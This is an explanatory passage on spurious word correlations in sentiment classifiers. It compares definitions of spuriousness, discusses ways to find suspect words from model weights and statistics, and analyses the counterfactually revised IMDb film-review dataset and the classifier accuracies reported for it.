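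They also doubt that balancing is desirable. Someone who hears only that a friend received a gift will assume that the friend is happy, which is a sensible default even though it is sometimes wrong. Likewise, treating "amazing" as praise when there is no other information seems more like knowledge of English than a mistake. This is a good objection to using the competency assumption as a general definition of spuriousness, but a weaker objection to using it to design a test of whether a system can do without the default.

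### A toy grammar

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares the causal definition with the competency assumption using a small invented language in which the causes of sentiment are known. Each sentence names a food, followed by a verb that may be negated and then an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". By construction, only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

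The grammar first chooses a food and a sentiment together:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

The parameter $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly "pizza" is correlated with positive sentiment. The positive share of "pizza" is $(1+\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha$ = 0.5 this is 0.75, which gives the word a Naive Bayes weight of +1.10, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. A word can therefore be correlated with a label without affecting it.

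The grammar then chooses the wording. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability $\beta_+$, and otherwise a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability $\beta_-$, and otherwise a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious"). The positive shares are then

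$$\text{negated verb: } \frac{1-\beta_+}{(1-\beta_+)+(1-\beta_-)} \qquad \text{favourable adjective: } \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}$$

Some values, chosen here for illustration, show how little these shares reveal about what determines the sentiment:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta_+$ | $\beta_-$ | Share for "pizza" | Share for negated verb | Share for favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
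| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every row, adding or removing a negation reverses the sentiment, and changing the food doesn't affect it. But in the top row, "pizza" predicts the label and negation doesn't. In the bottom row, no single word predicts the label, although the sentiment still depends entirely on the verb and the adjective. So a word can also be uncorrelated with a label that depends on it.

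Only the bottom row satisfies the competency assumption, and it requires people to write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious", which there is no reason to expect. Gardner and colleagues mostly attribute departures from the assumption to human bias in data collection. Eisenstein replies that departures also arise in mild settings that no one would reasonably call biased, and that as a grammar grows, it becomes vanishingly rare for every word to satisfy the assumption.

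He does think the difference between "pizza" and "delicious" matters for a classifier's reliability. A group of customers could easily dislike pizza, which would reverse the sign of $\alpha$, but it is much harder to imagine customers who use "delicious" as a criticism. Word meanings are fairly stable across kinds of text, while how often people say things varies a lot. This is a reason to expect that links without a causal path will also be the ones that fail on other data.

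But with real data, the analyst doesn't know the grammar. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. For film reviews, that knowledge might include the assumption that sentiment doesn't depend on who the actors are, even though some actors appear in better films than others.

### Words that matter without settling the label

Negation is awkward for both approaches. Eisenstein points out that neither of them distinguishes the negated verb from the adjective, although most people would say that "delicious" carries sentiment and "not" only reverses it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, try to capture such differences with two probabilities:

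- The probability of necessity: among texts that contain the word and have the label, how often would the label change if another word that fits the context took its place?
- The probability of sufficiency: among texts that lack the word and have a different label, how often would adding the word produce the label?

They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. "Spielberg" has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. Negation words have high necessity but, in their view, low sufficiency, so they are spurious but necessary. "Not" doesn't determine the label by itself, but a reader needs it to label "not good" correctly.

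To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues masked features in sentence pairs, had a language model fill the gaps with other words, and labelled the results themselves. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They estimated necessity at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. These figures are rough because the sample had only 20 examples.

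Joshi and colleagues report no such estimates for sufficiency, and the low value for "not" is open to doubt. In Eisenstein's grammar, adding a negation to any positive sentence without one makes it negative, so under the definition a negation's sufficiency for the negative label is 1. The value is presumably lower in real reviews, where an added "not" may fall in a clause unrelated to the verdict. Joshi and colleagues also admit that their definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of any word, which would make every word spurious to some degree. This position is close to that of Gardner and colleagues, but it still separates the words a classifier should ignore from those it should learn to use properly.

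The separation matters when someone tries to remove a classifier's reliance on a word. If a classifier can't detect "not", it treats "not good" and "good" the same. In the toy grammar with both $\beta$ values at 0.9, a classifier that uses only the adjective gets 90% of sentences right and misclassifies every negated one. With both at 0.5, it does no better than guessing. A classifier that uses both parts and how they combine gets everything right in both cases, and deleting "pizza" doesn't lower its accuracy.

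Joshi and colleagues observed the same pattern in a neural network trained on sentence pairs. They used a procedure that repeatedly finds where the network's internal representation encodes a feature and removes that part. Removing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on pairs where overlap is misleading because the sentences share many words but the second doesn't follow from the first.

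Balancing the data is gentler than hiding the word, because it only breaks the word's link with the label. For a necessary feature, balancing can help by giving more influence to rare combinations, such as positive texts with a negation. The classifier still depends on the feature afterward, as it should. When Joshi and colleagues trained a network on balanced data with high word overlap, the network still did poorly on pairs with low overlap.

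Ignoring "not" hurts a linear classifier less, because the word's weight moves the score by the same amount in "not good" and "not bad" and so can't represent how "not" reverses the meaning of the next word. The weight mostly reflects how often people use "not" in negative reviews.

### Four words and four definitions

The table applies each position to the same four words, assuming that each word is correlated with sentiment in the training data. The papers discuss only some of these cases, and the other entries follow from the papers' definitions.

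| Word | Causal definition | Competency assumption | Invariance judged with domain knowledge | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horror | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious, if the analyst decides that genre should not matter | Irrelevant |
| Spielberg | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious, if the analyst decides that the director should not matter | Irrelevant |
| amazing | Not spurious | Spurious | Not spurious | Slightly spurious, since it usually suffices in a short text |
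| not | Not spurious, except for any part of the link due to confounding | Spurious | Not spurious, though its frequency may vary between sources | Spurious but necessary |

The disagreement is almost entirely about whether "amazing" and "not" are spurious. Someone can remove "horror" and "Spielberg" from a sentiment classifier without settling it.

The choice of definition matters little for a classifier that will only see reviews from its training source, since even "horror" improves accuracy there. The causal definition is the natural choice for a classifier that has to work on other films, other sites or later years. It also fits the film-review experiment best, because the editors changed the opinion and left the genre alone. The competency assumption is more useful for building a test of language understanding, where a system shouldn't be able to score well by spotting "amazing". Necessity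 helps when deciding which words to delete, because the classifier can do without "Spielberg" but may need "not". All of these definitions require domain knowledge except the competency assumption, which treats every word as potentially spurious.

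## How can spurious words be found from a model's weights?

Judging relevance takes domain knowledge, and nobody wants to apply it to several thousand words one at a time. The weights of a linear classifier provide a shortlist. The usual procedure is simple:

1. Train the classifier on labelled reviews.
2. Sort its vocabulary by weight, from most negative to most positive.
3. Take the words at both ends, either a fixed number or all those beyond some cut-off.
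4. Read through them and decide which ones express an opinion. The rest are suspects.

Kaushik and colleagues picked out "horror" and "script" from the most heavily weighted words in their classifiers. Wang and Culotta used a cut-off of 1.0 on the absolute value of the weight, which left 366 words from their film-review sentences and 270 from their Kindle reviews. Their annotators marked 90 of 264 film words and 119 of 219 Kindle words as spurious. Spurious words are therefore common among heavily weighted words, at least in data of this kind.

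### What the size of a weight can hide

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, shows this with a linear model of the logarithm of hourly wages. The weight for not being a union member is the largest in magnitude, at −0.117, while the weight for a year of education is 0.055. But people differ by several years of education, while union membership is only 0 or 1. Multiplying the magnitude of each weight by the standard deviation of its feature gives about 0.14 for education and about 0.04 for union membership, which reverses their order.

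TF-IDF multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In a common version, the factor is ln 100, or 4.6, for a word found in 1% of reviews and ln 2, or 0.69, for a word found in half of them. One occurrence of the rare word moves the score by 1.0 if its weight is 0.22, while the common word needs a weight of 1.44 to do the same. Sorting by raw weight would then put the common word far above the rare one, even though they have the same effect.

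Even with plain counts, there are two reasonable ways to sort words. The weight measures how far one occurrence moves the score, so it is better for finding words that can flip a single review. The weight times the standard deviation of the word's count measures how much the word affects scores across the whole collection, so it is better for finding words that tilt many reviews slightly. If "Spielberg" appears in 1% of reviews with a weight of 1.5, and "movie" appears in half of them with a weight of 0.3, both come to about 0.15 on the second measure.

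A penalty on large weights shrinks rare words the most. In a logistic regression with one word and no bias, the weight $w$ under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ satisfies

$$n\left(p - \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}\right) = \lambda w$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews containing the word and $p$ is its positive share. For a share of 0.9, the weight without a penalty is 2.20. With $\lambda$ = 1, it is 1.24 for a word in 10 reviews, 1.99 for a word in 100 and 2.17 for a word in 1,000. A cut-off of 1.0 therefore means little unless one also knows the penalty.

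The penalty helps with rare words, but it doesn't make their weights reliable. If a word occurs in only two reviews, both positive, its weight in this model is 0.67 with $\lambda$ = 1 and would grow without limit with no penalty. If one of those reviews were negative, the weight would be zero. *Word Vector Enrichment of Low Frequency Words in the Bag-of-Words Model* (2017) notes that such words don't give the algorithm enough information to determine their correct influence.

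Correlated words cause a different kind of error, because the algorithm can divide weight between them in many ways. In the wage data, age and years of experience rise together. In scikit-learn's analysis, the model was refitted 25 times, each time without a fifth of the data. Whenever experience had a positive weight, age had a negative one, and vice versa. When age was dropped from the model, the weight of experience barely varied.

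Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together, and the pair should move the score by 1.5. A ridge penalty gives each word a weight of 0.75, so both fall below a cut-off of 1.0 and are left off the shortlist, even though naming the director still moves the score by 1.5. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this choice is unstable, and a dropped feature may still be related to the outcome. A word's absence from the shortlist is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

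### A neutral word that the classifier needs

A word can also have a large weight without being correlated with the label. Suppose every favourable review uses "great" once as praise, no unfavourable review does, and half the reviews of each kind name *The Great Gatsby* once. "Gatsby" is then uncorrelated with the label, but a classifier that counts words can give it a large negative weight to offset the "great" in the title.

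| Review | "great" | "Gatsby" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, *The Great Gatsby* | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Positive, another film | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Negative, *The Great Gatsby* | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Negative, another film | 0 | 0 | −1 |

"Gatsby" has a positive share of 0.5. But "great" alone can't separate the two middle rows, because its count includes uses in the title. An SVM trained on these four reviews gives "great" a weight of +2, "Gatsby" a weight of −2, and a bias of −1, which produces the scores in the table. The negative weight on "Gatsby" cancels the contribution of "great" from the title. Someone reading the list of weights would probably mistake "Gatsby" for a spurious negative word, but deleting it would make the classifier worse.

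Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general two-feature case, in which one feature carries the signal plus noise and the other carries only noise. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

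$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With the variances of 0.8 and 0.5 used in the paper's illustrations and a correlation of 0.8, the useless-looking feature gets a weight as large as the informative one. The ratio of the first weight to the second has no upper limit, since $s_2$ can be arbitrarily small.

They also discuss a correction from earlier work by Haufe and others, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's score. For the four reviews above, this gives 0.5 for "great" and zero for "Gatsby". These values are useful to list beside the weights, but the correction won't give zero for "horror", which really is correlated with the label.

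Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that one can't interpret a model's weights without knowing how its features are correlated. The same pair of weights could cancel out noise in one dataset and combine two independent pieces of evidence in another. They conclude that methods that give importance to suppressors can't be used to diagnose confounding. That seems right if the weights are the only evidence, but checking a word's positive share is enough to catch "Gatsby". It is less clear how often suppressors occur among the heavily weighted words of real sentiment classifiers, though film titles such as *Good Will Hunting* and *A Beautiful Mind* suggest there are at least some.

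### Refitting on resampled reviews

Unstable weights are easier to catch. The analyst retrains the classifier on many random samples of the reviews and checks which words keep their weights. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed this idea into a general method for choosing features. As *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) describes it, one runs the selection procedure on many subsamples and keeps the features it selects more often than a cut-off frequency. For a word list, a word could count as selected if it has one of the twenty largest weights for a label.

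A word with a small Naive Bayes weight can have stronger evidence behind it than a word with a large one. A word found in 10 reviews, 8 of them positive, has a weight of about 1.39. Redrawing those ten reviews at random with replacement gives ten positive reviews about 11% of the time and five or fewer about 3% of the time, so the weight can range from very large to negative. A word found in 500 reviews, 64% of them positive, has a weight of only 0.58, but that weight stays between about 0.40 and 0.76 in 95% of resamples.

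Some words in real lists are fairly unstable and often drop out when the model is refit. *Quantitative Analysis of Narrative Reports of Psychedelic Drugs* (2012) trained a classifier to tell which of ten drugs a written report described, using 1,000 reports and ignoring any word found in fewer than five. The procedure chose 110 words. The median word reappeared in 77% of the refits, but a quarter of the words reappeared in about 53% or fewer.

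Some models rank features differently when retrained on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that importance rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they illustrate the problem by retraining tree-based models with a different random seed. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect a single model, stay the same across retraining and also order every feature, so they recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best solution, so changing the seed shouldn't matter, but reporting a tie still seems sensible for "Steven" and "Spielberg".

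However, a stable correlation can still be due to chance. Suppose a word with no real link to sentiment happens to appear in 37 positive and 13 negative reviews. Resamples will have positive shares around 0.74, and almost none will fall to 0.5, because they are all drawn from the same reviews. The word will look as stable as one with a real link to sentiment. Catching it requires either new reviews or a test that allows for the number of words examined. Ravuru and Srivastava check patterns on new texts by splitting the labelled texts in two and requiring a pattern to be significantly associated with a label in one part and then again in the other.

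### Testing the data instead of the model

Gardner and colleagues leave the classifier out of it and test each word's share in the data. For a word that occurs $n$ times with a positive share $p$, they compute

$$z = \frac{p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

which is the number of standard errors between the share and one half. (Their own main example is a collection of sentence pairs with three labels, where one third takes the place of one half.)

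For a single word chosen in advance, a $z$ of 2 would be decent evidence of a real tilt. Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words, and about 700 of those would exceed 1.96 by luck alone. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate of 0.01 by the number of words. The threshold then comes to about $z$ = 5, and the probability of even one false alarm across the vocabulary is at most about 1%. Solving for the share gives

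$$p = 0.5 + \frac{5}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

A word seen 100 times needs a share of 0.75 to pass, while a word seen 10,000 times needs only 0.525. By this formula, a word seen fewer than 25 times can't pass. The formula's approximation is poor for small counts, and an exact calculation lowers the minimum to 22 occurrences, all with the same label.

The threshold is very strict for a dataset as small as the one in the film-review experiment. In the invented example where low-budget films gave "horror" a positive share of 0.36, the word has a $z$ of about −2 if it appears in 50 reviews, and would need to appear in about 320 of the 1,707 reviews to reach −5. The test would therefore miss many words that have a real correlation with sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava use a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the proportion of false alarms among the flagged patterns instead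 of ruling out nearly all of them. This is probably the better choice for a shortlist that a person will read anyway.

In a very large dataset, by contrast, the test flags words whose tilt toward one label is real but tiny. A share of 0.525 corresponds to a Naive Bayes weight of only 0.10. Among the sentence pairs, the words most strongly associated with the label for "neither follows nor contradicts" were "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues regard such words as part of the problem and ran tests on neural networks to support this view.

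They also count every appearance of a word separately, which matters little for single sentences but could matter a lot for reviews. If 50 reviews each contain "horror" four times, the formula treats these as 200 independent observations and doubles $z$, from about −2 to −4, although there are only 50 opinions. Counting a word at most once per review avoids this.

An older way to rank words is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for the positive label is

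$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{positive})}$$

With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the denominator is always 0.5, so PMI ranks words by positive share and ignores how often they occur. Three invented words show how much this matters:

| Occurrences | Positive share | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
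| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 6.0 |

The two measures rank the words in opposite orders. PMI gives its highest possible value to a word that occurs once, so its users have to pick a minimum count, and Gardner and colleagues object that this cut-off is arbitrary. But the word with a share of 0.75 would mislead a classifier far more in any single review than the word with a share of 0.53. It makes sense to look at both measures, because PMI measures the size of the tilt and $z$ measures the evidence that there is one.

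Some researchers multiply PMI by a measure of frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that weighting by the plain frequency of word pairs let very common, uninformative pairs dominate the list. Only one of the top fifteen pairs for contradictory sentences, "nobody is", contained an explicit negation. Weighting by the logarithm of the frequency moved more negations to the top. This is an improvement if one already expects negations to be spurious, but it doesn't provide a principled cutoff for the list.

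### Sorting the suspects automatically

Wang and Culotta tried to automate the judgement about relevance as well. Their film-review list has "spielberg" and "animated" alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" at the positive end, and "seagal" and "heavy" alongside "boring" and "failure" at the negative end. Because the weights don't separate the opinion words from the others, Wang and Culotta looked for further evidence in the sentences around each word.

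Their method imitates an experiment in which someone swaps a word and checks whether the label changes. For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they take up to five words on either side of it and use BERT, a neural language model, to turn this context into a list of numbers. They then search the dataset for the sentence $s^*$ that has the most similar context around some other word and doesn't contain $w$. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of the word over its $N$ sentences is

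$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

For example, the closest match for "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is "it's rare to see a movie that". The first phrase is positive and the second is negative, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A phrase about Spielberg's direction matches one about the direction of someone named Kevin. Both are positive, so the pair adds nothing to the sum for "spielberg".

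A dataset of 10,662 sentences often contains no good match. If 90% of the sentences with "spielberg" are positive, their average label is 0.8. Matching them with unrelated sentences, half of them positive, gives an estimated effect of 0.8, which only reproduces the original correlation. The estimated effects of the eight words on the film-review list were indeed very similar, but the words differed in how closely their matched contexts resembled the originals.

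Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Its inputs include the estimated effect (also computed from only the five closest matches, and weighted by similarity), several measures of match quality, the word's weight in the original classifier, and the differences between the matched contexts. Their annotators labeled the words.

They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier correctly orders a randomly chosen spurious word and a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The comparison also covers two datasets of abusive comments, and tests each classifier both on its own dataset and on the other one for the same task:

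| Dataset tested | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but every word in the test had a high weight, which makes the task harder. The classifier transfers quite well, and in two cases it did better with labels from the other dataset. Annotators could therefore label a few hundred words in one collection and get a rough sorting of the words in another. The paper's text describes the tweets as the only case where transfer hurt, but its table shows the large loss on toxic comments.

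Match quality was a stronger sign of a genuine word than the estimated effect was. In the film-review version, average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 and the effect had 0.8. Perhaps opinion words tend to appear in stock phrases, which are easy to match closely, while names and topics appear in more unusual ones. If so, the classifier partly detects stock phrasing and should have trouble with rare genuine words. Wang and Culotta do trace many of its errors to genuine words that occur too few times to find good matches. For the film reviews, the classifier ranked "refreshing", "horrible" and "uninspired" as the most genuine words, and "Russian" and "benigni" among the most spurious. It also ranked "unintentional" among the most spurious, although the word expresses sentiment in a phrase like "unintentional comedy".

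They then deleted words from the sentiment classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where the spurious words mislead the classifier, AUC rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for Kindle reviews. On sentences where those words help, it fell by about 20% in both datasets. Both test sets contained more sentences where the words help, so overall performance gradually fell as they deleted more words.

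As an alternative, Wang and Culotta trained a classifier using only words from two published lists of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative terms. It scored roughly 0.05 to 0.2 lower than their own method across the four datasets. The lists omit "typo", which is a real complaint about a Kindle book, and they don't distinguish between "joke" used for something funny and "joke" used to criticize a film.

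### Deciding which words are relevant

Neural networks have no single weight per word, so researchers estimate each word's contribution to a prediction with attribution scores. A person still has to judge whether a high-scoring word is spurious. *CoBA* (2025) found that for one favourable review of a Nancy Drew film, the most important word to a BERT classifier was "Nancy". A reader has to know that "Nancy" is a name to suspect that the correlation is spurious.

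*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) tries to do without this knowledge. The method flags words whose attribution scores are in roughly the top quarter for their text, has a language model replace them, and keeps the new text only if the classifier's predicted label stays the same. But this flags words in every text, including the words of praise in a clearly positive review. The label check also depends on the same classifier that may rely on spurious words, so the method can discard the new text in the cases where that reliance is strongest. For example, if the classifier calls a review negative only because of "horror", replacing "horror" will change the prediction, and the method will discard the new text.

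Filtering out obvious correlations comes closer to judging which ones are relevant. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits a language model's internal representation of a text into many features with short descriptions, such as "offensive language", and looks for features that often occur together. It then drops pairs whose descriptions mean nearly the same thing. In a collection of online comments, this method found that offensive language often occurred with mentions of race, gender and religion. For sentiment, the filter might drop the link between praise and a positive label and keep the link between horror and a negative one. It would also keep links that are surprising but real, so someone would still have to check the results.

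A person can settle most of these cases, as Wang and Culotta's annotators did. Another way to test the words still in doubt is to change only the opinion in a review and see which words change.

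## What happened when people rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment?

Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews, making favourable reviews unfavourable and vice versa. They then trained classifiers on the original reviews, on the revised reviews, and on both together, and tested each classifier on both kinds of review.

### Collecting the revisions

The reviews came from a standard collection of 50,000 labelled IMDb film reviews, half of them meant for training. Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the training reviews, which left 20,000, and drew 2,500 of these at random, half positive and half negative.

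The editors were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to live in the United States, have completed at least 500 tasks, and have an approval rate above 97%. Each worker saw a review with its new label and had to make a few changes so that the label fit and the text stayed coherent, without changing anything unnecessarily. Two workers revised each review.

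The revisions are useful for studying neutral words because unnecessary changes were banned. An editor who changes only what the new label requires will leave "horror" in place, whereas the word would disappear if someone reversed the label by writing a new review of another film.

Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment hadn't changed or because the text was spam. When both revisions of a review passed, they picked one at random. They approved no revision for 60 reviews, so the final dataset has 2,440 pairs instead of 2,500. If each of those 60 reviews had two rejected revisions, they account for 120 rejections out of 5,000, or 2.4%. Nearly all the rejections therefore seem to have come in pairs, probably because a few reviews were hard to reverse.

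They used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for choosing the classifiers' settings and 488 for testing. Wang and Culotta, who later worked with the same data, report that 856 of the original training reviews are positive and 851 are negative. The revised set has 851 positive and 856 negative reviews, so the combined training data contain 1,707 reviews with each label.

Workers earned $0.65 per revision and took about five minutes in the pilot studies, or $7.80 an hour, slightly above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. At that rate, revising each of 2,500 reviews twice would cost $3,250 and take a little over 400 hours. The whole study cost $10,778, including a second task with sentence pairs. A separate group of workers checked the new labels for the sentence pairs, but only the researchers checked the revised film reviews. They rejected only revisions that were plainly wrong, so they could have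 accepted some that changed more than necessary.

### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common kinds of edit. Editors replaced or inserted modifiers, inserted whole phrases, weakened praise with qualifiers, changed numerical ratings, presented a fact as a mere hope, hinted at sarcasm, or described the same thing from a different perspective. Three examples show how differently these edits affect a bag of words:

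| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Changing a rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

The first edit leaves "fantastic" in a review that is now negative. A classifier that counts words can register the change only through the added words, such as "supposed". The second edit adds "minutes", which has nothing to do with the quality of a film. The third may be invisible to the classifier, because the software library that Kaushik and colleagues used, scikit-learn, ignores one-character words such as "3" and "8" by default. (The same editor also changed "worst" to "wildest", which a word count does pick up.)

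Some edits are very small. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes a separate set of revisions of the same 488 test reviews, made by writers who also had to keep the text factually consistent. One 35-word review became positive when a writer changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". The positive version still contains "bad", because the reviewer mentions a bad review in the newspaper. A reader can tell that "bad" doesn't describe the film, but a bag-of-words classifier doesn't take into account what the word refers to.

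When editors turned negative reviews into positive ones, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste". The ten words they inserted most often were mostly plain praise, including "great", "good", "best", "well", "amazing" and "better". When they turned positive reviews into negative ones, "bad" was the only obvious criticism among the ten words they inserted most often. "Movie" and "film" topped both the inserted and the removed words in these revisions, presumably because editors often rewrote phrases that contained them. People seem to praise films with a small stock of words and criticise them in more varied ways, although ten words per list is weak evidence for that.

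### How far two editors agreed

Two workers revised each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could check whether both had changed the same places. The researchers marked every position in the original review where a worker had replaced or inserted something. They then divided the number of positions both workers had changed by the number at least one had changed. This measure, the Jaccard similarity, is 100% if the workers changed exactly the same positions and zero if they had none in common.

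The overall similarity was only 25.5%, but the editors agreed more than this suggests, because the measure counts the unmatched positions from both editors. If two editors each change ten positions and have four in common, they change sixteen different positions between them, so the similarity is 4/16, or 25%. The last column below converts the other values in the same way.

| Length of review (words and punctuation marks) | Agreement | Positions in common if each editor changes ten |
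|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 41.6% | 5.9 |
| 51–100 | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 101–150 | 26.3% | 4.2 |
| 151–200 | 23.4% | 3.8 |
| 201–250 | 21.6% | 3.6 |
| 251–300 | 20.3% | 3.4 |
| 301–329 | 16.2% | 2.8 |
| All reviews | 25.5% | 4.1 |

Agreement was 19.3% for replacements alone and 14.3% for insertions alone. Both were lower than the combined figure, probably because one editor sometimes inserted a word where the other replaced one.

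Two editors can both produce a convincing negative review by attacking different parts of the film, so low agreement between them doesn't make the new labels unreliable. Longer reviews offer more parts to attack, which would explain why agreement falls with length. Low agreement does show that there is no single set of necessary changes. The words one editor left alone will often include opinion words that another would have changed, so the unedited text only roughly matches the neutral text.

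### The neutral words

Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM and a Naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF values. When they trained on only one of the two sets, the words with the highest weights included the following seemingly irrelevant ones. The columns show which label each word goes with in the original reviews, and the grouping is only for convenience.

| | Toward positive | Toward negative |
|---|---|---|
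| Genre and subject matter | romantic, life, lives | horror, jesus, script |
| Pronouns and similar words | my, it, its, both | your, own, something |
| Verbs | will, has, works, gives | cannot, seems |
| Others | especially | even, instead, minutes, effort |

There is no obvious reason for "my" to go with praise and "your" with criticism. But some of the other words on the list can be relevant to sentiment. "The ending works" is praise, "a lazy effort" is criticism, and "Jesus" may be an exclamation in one review and the main character in another. The researchers decided for themselves which words were irrelevant, whereas Wang and Culotta used independent annotators for their word lists.

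A classifier trained on the revised reviews also learns from these words, but it should associate them with the opposite sentiment. A negative review of a horror film still contains "horror" after it is rewritten to be positive, so a word that appeared more often in negative reviews among the originals appears more often in positive ones among the revisions. When the training data includes both sets, the two associations roughly cancel, and Kaushik and colleagues report that the words stopped predicting sentiment.

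Kaushik and colleagues' evidence that spurious words lost their influence is a chart of the SVM's thirty most important words. A word can drop off that chart and still have some weight, so it is safer to say, as they do in their theoretical follow-up, that little weight remains than to say none does. They published no such chart for Naive Bayes.

They explain the result by saying that editors never change these words, since the words have no bearing on the opinion. This is mostly right but a bit too strong. Both "minutes" and "even" are on the list, yet an editor inserted "minutes" in one of their examples, and "even" was among the ten words that editors inserted most often in both directions. The two sets won't balance exactly for such words.

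*CORE* (2022), a paper on automating this kind of edit, provides an independent check. It measured how strongly each word is tied to a label in the combined data, using the same sort of $z$ score as Gardner and colleagues. The highest-scoring negative words are "bad" (16.9), "worst" (16.7), "terrible" (15.4) and "boring" (15.1), and the highest-scoring positive words are "great" (19.4), "best" (11.5), "amazing" (11.3) and "wonderful" (9.5). All eight express opinions. The scores come from counting words in the data, so they don't depend on any particular classifier. These are only the top scores, so they don't show how close "horror" came to an even split.

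### How accurate the classifiers were

Each classifier labeled the sentiment of the 488 original test reviews and their revised versions. Random guessing would get about half right in either set.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | Naive Bayes, original test | Naive Bayes, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 50.9% | 88.7% |
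| Both together (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 84.3% | 42.8% |

Classifiers trained on the original reviews did decently on original reviews but were useless on revised ones. Classifiers trained on the revised reviews did the reverse, so the revised reviews are no cleaner than the originals as training data, because they contain the same neutral words with the labels switched.

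A classifier that used only the words the editors left alone would give both versions of a review the same label and be right about exactly one of them, so its accuracies on the original and revised reviews would add up to 100%. In general, the amount by which the sum exceeds 100% equals the share of pairs the classifier gets entirely right minus the share it gets entirely wrong. This difference is 80.0 + 51.0 − 100, or 31 percentage points, for the SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews, and 71 points for the SVM trained on the combined data. The first SVM got at most 51% of the pairs entirely right, since it was right about only 51% of the revised versions. The second got at least 71% of the pairs entirely right.

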